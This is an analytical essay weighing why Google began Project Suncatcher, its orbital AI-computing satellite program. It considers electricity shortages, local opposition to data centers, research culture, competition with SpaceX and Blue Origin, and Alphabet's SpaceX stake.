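Google exposed its chips to radiation in February 2025. Whatever led to the project must have happened by then, and probably some months earlier, since such a test takes planning.

The electricity shortage was already apparent in 2024, when Dominion warned of waits of up to seven years and the capacity price in PJM rose ninefold. Google was worried enough about its future supply to sign an agreement that October with Kairos Power, which is developing small nuclear reactors. A manager who knew this could reasonably have asked researchers to look for power in unusual places.

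Local opposition was a much smaller problem then. Heatmap Pro counted only six canceled projects in 2024. Google had already had trouble in Dublin and Santiago, so the timing doesn't completely rule out opposition as an early influence. But the Dublin refusal was partly about grid capacity, and two foreign disputes would be a weak reason to put computing in orbit. The polls and most of the disputes that reporters mentioned when covering the launch came much later.

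The withdrawal in Indianapolis came six weeks before Google announced Suncatcher, too late to have prompted the project. By the time of the announcement, Google had a preprint with nine authors, radiation results and a partner to build the satellites, and it could not have arranged all that in six weeks. At most, the defeat could have affected when or how Google went public, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it did.

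### Why the first launch came early

Opposition grew quickly in 2026, so it could still have made Google hurry. But Maxwell gives no reason for the faster timeline, and Google's plans changed less than her report suggests. Google added a smaller test before the mission with two linked satellites. That mission was due by early 2027 and is now due at some point in 2027, so it is no earlier than before and may be later.

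The extra test has a good engineering explanation. Korolov reported that Google wanted data it could get only in space, and an existing Planet spacecraft was a quick way to get it. Google called the satellite "MVP", which in the software industry usually means "minimum viable product", a stripped-down first version built to learn from. The test could reveal unexpected failures in the chips or cooling before the team finishes the next two satellites.

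The UMass poll can't have influenced the launch. The university published it ten days before Google announced the launch, when the satellite must have been nearly ready to ship. Earlier events, such as the surge in cancellations at the start of the year, could in principle have done so, but it is hard to see how four chips that run one at a time would help Google with a county council. An early launch would do more to show rivals, partners and Google's own executives that the project was making progress.

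### Where Google spends its money

If Google saw orbit as the way out of a power shortage, it would spend heavily to get there, but Suncatcher appears to be a small project. Google hasn't published a budget for it, but NPR describes Beals's team as small, and Pichai described the first step as sending up "tiny racks of machines", according to Quartz. Google's forecast for capital spending in 2026 is $180 billion to $190 billion, or about $500 million a day, most of it on the ground. If Suncatcher costs $100 million a year, which is only a guess, that equals about five hours of Google's capital spending. Pichai gave the forecast in May, and Google may have revised it since, but no plausible revision would change the comparison much.

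Google's commitment has grown since the launch. On 19 November it announced an agreement to fly satellites on New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket. EconoTimes' *Google Selects Blue Origin for 2029 Orbital AI Satellite Launch* (2026) gives the launch date as early 2029 and reports that each satellite should have about as much computing capacity as a data center rack. Beals (2026) still called the project a "long-term moonshot" in *We’re partnering with Blue Origin on our first heavy-lift Project Suncatcher launch*.

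One heavy rocket could carry only a small part of a data center. New Glenn can lift about 45 tonnes to low orbit. At 20 kg per kilowatt, a full load would supply a little over 2 MW, about a tenth of what a medium-sized data center uses. The figure is probably lower, since a rocket can carry less to a sun-synchronous orbit.

Google's power deals on Earth are far larger. The Kairos agreement alone is for up to 500 MW by 2035, which would take more than 200 full New Glenn rockets to match in orbit. OODA Loop also lists investments in Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is trying to build a fusion plant, and Fervo, which drills for geothermal energy. In December 2025, a month after Google announced Suncatcher, its parent company Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, a developer of power plants and data centers, for $4.75 billion plus debt.

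Some of these are also long-term bets. The first Kairos reactor is due around 2030, and nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. A small investment in orbital solar power is therefore consistent with Google's energy strategy, though it is one of the smallest and longest-term parts of it.

Google is also trying to make better use of existing grids. In August 2025 it announced agreements with two utilities, Indiana Michigan Power and the Tennessee Valley Authority, to reduce the power its AI computing uses when demand is high. It has since joined the chipmaker Nvidia and the startup Emerald AI in an alliance for data centers that adjust their power use to grid conditions. This flexibility could bring a data center online years before any satellite could replace it.

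Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's global head of data center energy, discussed both power and local opposition at a conference shortly after the launch. According to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*, she put the cost of computing in orbit at up to 100 times the cost on the ground and said, "Let's explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial." Her figure is far above the one and a half to three times in the cost models that Canales reviewed. She may have been assuming today's launch prices and tiny scale, or she may have been exaggerating to make a point.

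TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?* reported that Corio also said the United States has enough power and that the real bottlenecks are permits and the studies utilities carry out before connecting a data center. She blamed much of the local backlash on newer, less experienced developers. She said Google prepays for grid upgrades over 15 to 20 years in more than nine states, posts bonds to pay for restoring sites, and no longer asks local governments to sign nondisclosure agreements. TechRadar points out that established companies such as Oracle have faced resistance too, and Google's own defeat in Indianapolis also doesn't fit her account well.

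Her job gives her a reason to defend building on Earth, but it also means she knows more than almost anyone about how hard that is. Her answer to both problems was to build more carefully on the ground. Commitments of 15 to 20 years would keep Google paying for some of these sites into the 2040s, well after Pichai expects data centers in orbit to seem normal.

### A pitch from Google's researchers

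Suncatcher came from a research group, and the people who started it had to persuade senior management. In *Google's "Suncatcher" announced* (Smith, 2025), the designer Stewart Smith describes working with Agüera y Arcas and Beals on interactive visualizations of the satellites, which the researchers used to pitch the project to executives including Pichai and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin. Smith wrote that the visualizations helped win approval, though he had an interest in advertising the work.

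Smith's account of the pitch is the best evidence about how Google made the decision, although Smith doesn't say when the pitch took place or which arguments worked. Smith describes researchers who had an idea and needed executives to agree to it. They may well have told Pichai about overloaded grids. But if Google had started the project to solve a problem with its data centers, managers responsible for energy or construction would probably have asked for it.

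Google also has a history of funding projects like this. Beals compared Suncatcher to the company's quantum computing work, which began a decade earlier, and to the self-driving cars it began developing over 15 years ago. The car project became Waymo, which now provides millions of trips. A company with that experience may not need a crisis to fund a small team for ten years, since one success on Waymo's scale would pay for many failures.

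This tradition also fits the advice in the preprint to start years before launches are cheap. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues add that the number of launches is unlikely to grow fast enough to bring prices down without large new customers besides SpaceX, and that AI computing in space could be one of them. Google could therefore help create the low prices its plan depends on by becoming such a customer, but launching a handful of test satellites won't be enough.

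Long-range research explains the small budget, distant dates and series of modest tests better than an urgent power shortage does. But long-range research could have pursued some other ambitious idea, and the researchers chose computing in orbit because they expect AI to need enormous amounts of energy.

### Rivals, shares and investors

Competition is harder to judge because the companies involved are also each other's suppliers. SpaceX launched Google's first satellite, and Blue Origin will launch the heavier ones. Both also want to operate computing satellites. In addition to SpaceX's proposed million satellites, Blue Origin proposed a network of 51,600 in March 2026, called Project Sunrise, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. *Data Centers in Space* (Rising, 2026) reported that Starcloud has proposed 88,000 satellites with 20 GW of computing capacity.

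Google has a lot to lose if a competitor succeeds in orbit without it. SpaceX already rents out computing on Earth and agreed in May to supply the AI company Anthropic with 300 MW of computing capacity from more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Quartz reports that Anthropic also expressed interest in working with SpaceX on data centers in orbit. If orbit became the cheapest place to run AI, SpaceX would own both the computers and the cheapest way to launch them, and Google would be buying launches from a company competing for its customers. A test satellite is an inexpensive way for Google to prepare for that possibility, even if Google thinks it unlikely.

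But competition with SpaceX can't easily explain why the project began. SpaceX filed its plan almost a year after Google's first radiation tests, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Google was working on the idea before it went mainstream. Competition with Starcloud is a more plausible explanation, since Starcloud published a white paper on orbital data centers in 2024. Google's preprint discusses proposals for single giant spacecraft and explains why many small ones would be easier to build, so its researchers were clearly following others' work, though it is less clear that they were worried about a startup.

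Competition fits the extra launch in 2026 better, since SpaceX and Blue Origin had both filed their plans by the end of March. But Google has never said it was responding to them, and the engineering explanation is enough on its own.

Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, with a stake of 6.11% at the end of 2025. TechRadar puts SpaceX's market value at roughly $1.8 trillion, which would make that stake worth about $110 billion today, though SpaceX's public offering has probably diluted it. Without dilution, a 1% rise in SpaceX's value would gain Alphabet about $1.1 billion on paper, probably far more than Suncatcher has cost. Orbital computing supports part of SpaceX's valuation, so Alphabet benefits if investors take the idea seriously.

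But Suncatcher would be a strange way to support Alphabet's investment in SpaceX. Google chose SpaceX's competitor for its first heavy launch, and Corio told a public audience that computing in space could cost 100 times as much. The investor Jim Chanos, who bets on share prices falling, promptly used her remark to question SpaceX's prospects. There is also no sign that computing satellites mattered to SpaceX's value when Google began its tests in early 2025. The stake gives Alphabet a reason to be pleased if Suncatcher works, but it probably had little to do with Google's decision to start the project.

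Investor enthusiasm explains the behavior of smaller companies better than Google's. According to Rising, Starcloud raised $170 million in March and another $250 million in August, at a valuation of about $2.3 billion. Cowboy Space, founded by Baiju Bhatt of the trading app Robinhood, raised $275 million for orbital data centers and its own rockets. Planet, which built Google's satellite, also has shareholders to impress. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* describes the company trying to balance shareholders' excitement about the Google contract against the fact that the technology is years away.

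A fashionable idea can decide whether a startup raises money or closes. Google spends more on capital projects in two days than those three investments combined. It might still enjoy the kind of publicity that a haiku written on a satellite attracts, but it doesn't need investors to pay for Suncatcher.

### How much electricity explains

The case for electricity shortages as the decisive reason is stronger than Google's announcements suggest. The shortage was visible before February 2025, when Google was already signing unusual contracts for future power. Demand for its AI services now exceeds supply. Google is paying SpaceX about $1 billion a month for computing on the ground, according to Jezebel's *Google Throwing an Extra Billion Dollars a Month at SpaceX* (2026). This suggests that Google can't build its own fast enough. If permits for new power plants take as long as Johnston says,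 a company that expects AI to keep growing could conclude that it will eventually be unable to expand enough on the ground, and that it has to start on an alternative years ahead.

Some of this evidence is ambiguous. Google might be renting computers because it lacks chips or finished buildings rather than electricity. More importantly, Suncatcher can't relieve a current electricity shortage. Google's researchers expected launch prices to stay too high until the mid-2030s, and Beals doesn't expect orbit to be cheaper than the ground within five years. A company short of power in 2025 would not have chosen this project as the remedy. Google instead bought power, prepaid for grid upgrades and agreed to cut its use at peak times.

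Electricity is still part of the reason for Suncatcher. Its researchers set out to meet the expected growth in AI's energy use, and the project would make little sense without that growth. But the forecast concerns the 2030s and beyond, and Google might have acted on it even if every American utility could connect a data center within a year. Trouble with today's grids probably made the idea easier to sell to Pichai and Brin, but there is no good evidence that it was decisive or that it brought the first launch forward.

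### How much local opposition explains

The best evidence for local opposition as a reason comes from Corio, who named permits as one of the two real bottlenecks. Google's bonds and its decision to give up nondisclosure agreements show that residents' complaints can change how it builds. The preprint also mentions land and water, which residents often complain about. The extra satellite flew in the year when opposition grew fastest.

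None of this shows that local complaints led to Google's satellite plan. Permits can be slow without any protest, and TechRadar's report doesn't specify whether Corio meant permits for data centers or for the power lines and plants that supply them. A company can also want to use less land and water for environmental reasons, as Planet presumably does when it calls the project a way to "help life on Earth". Corio, the Google executive who spoke most directly about the backlash, argued against going to space before trying everything on the ground.

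The public evidence therefore suggests that local opposition is background to Suncatcher rather than a cause of it. Apart from a few early disputes, the opposition came too late to explain why the project began, and nobody at Google has linked it to the project's pace. A small private influence is possible, and an internal message connecting the early launch to rejected permits would change that conclusion. But Google made large concessions in Hermantown, which suggests that it still considers local consent worth seeking. It won approval for its data center there the same day that Beals announced the haiku.
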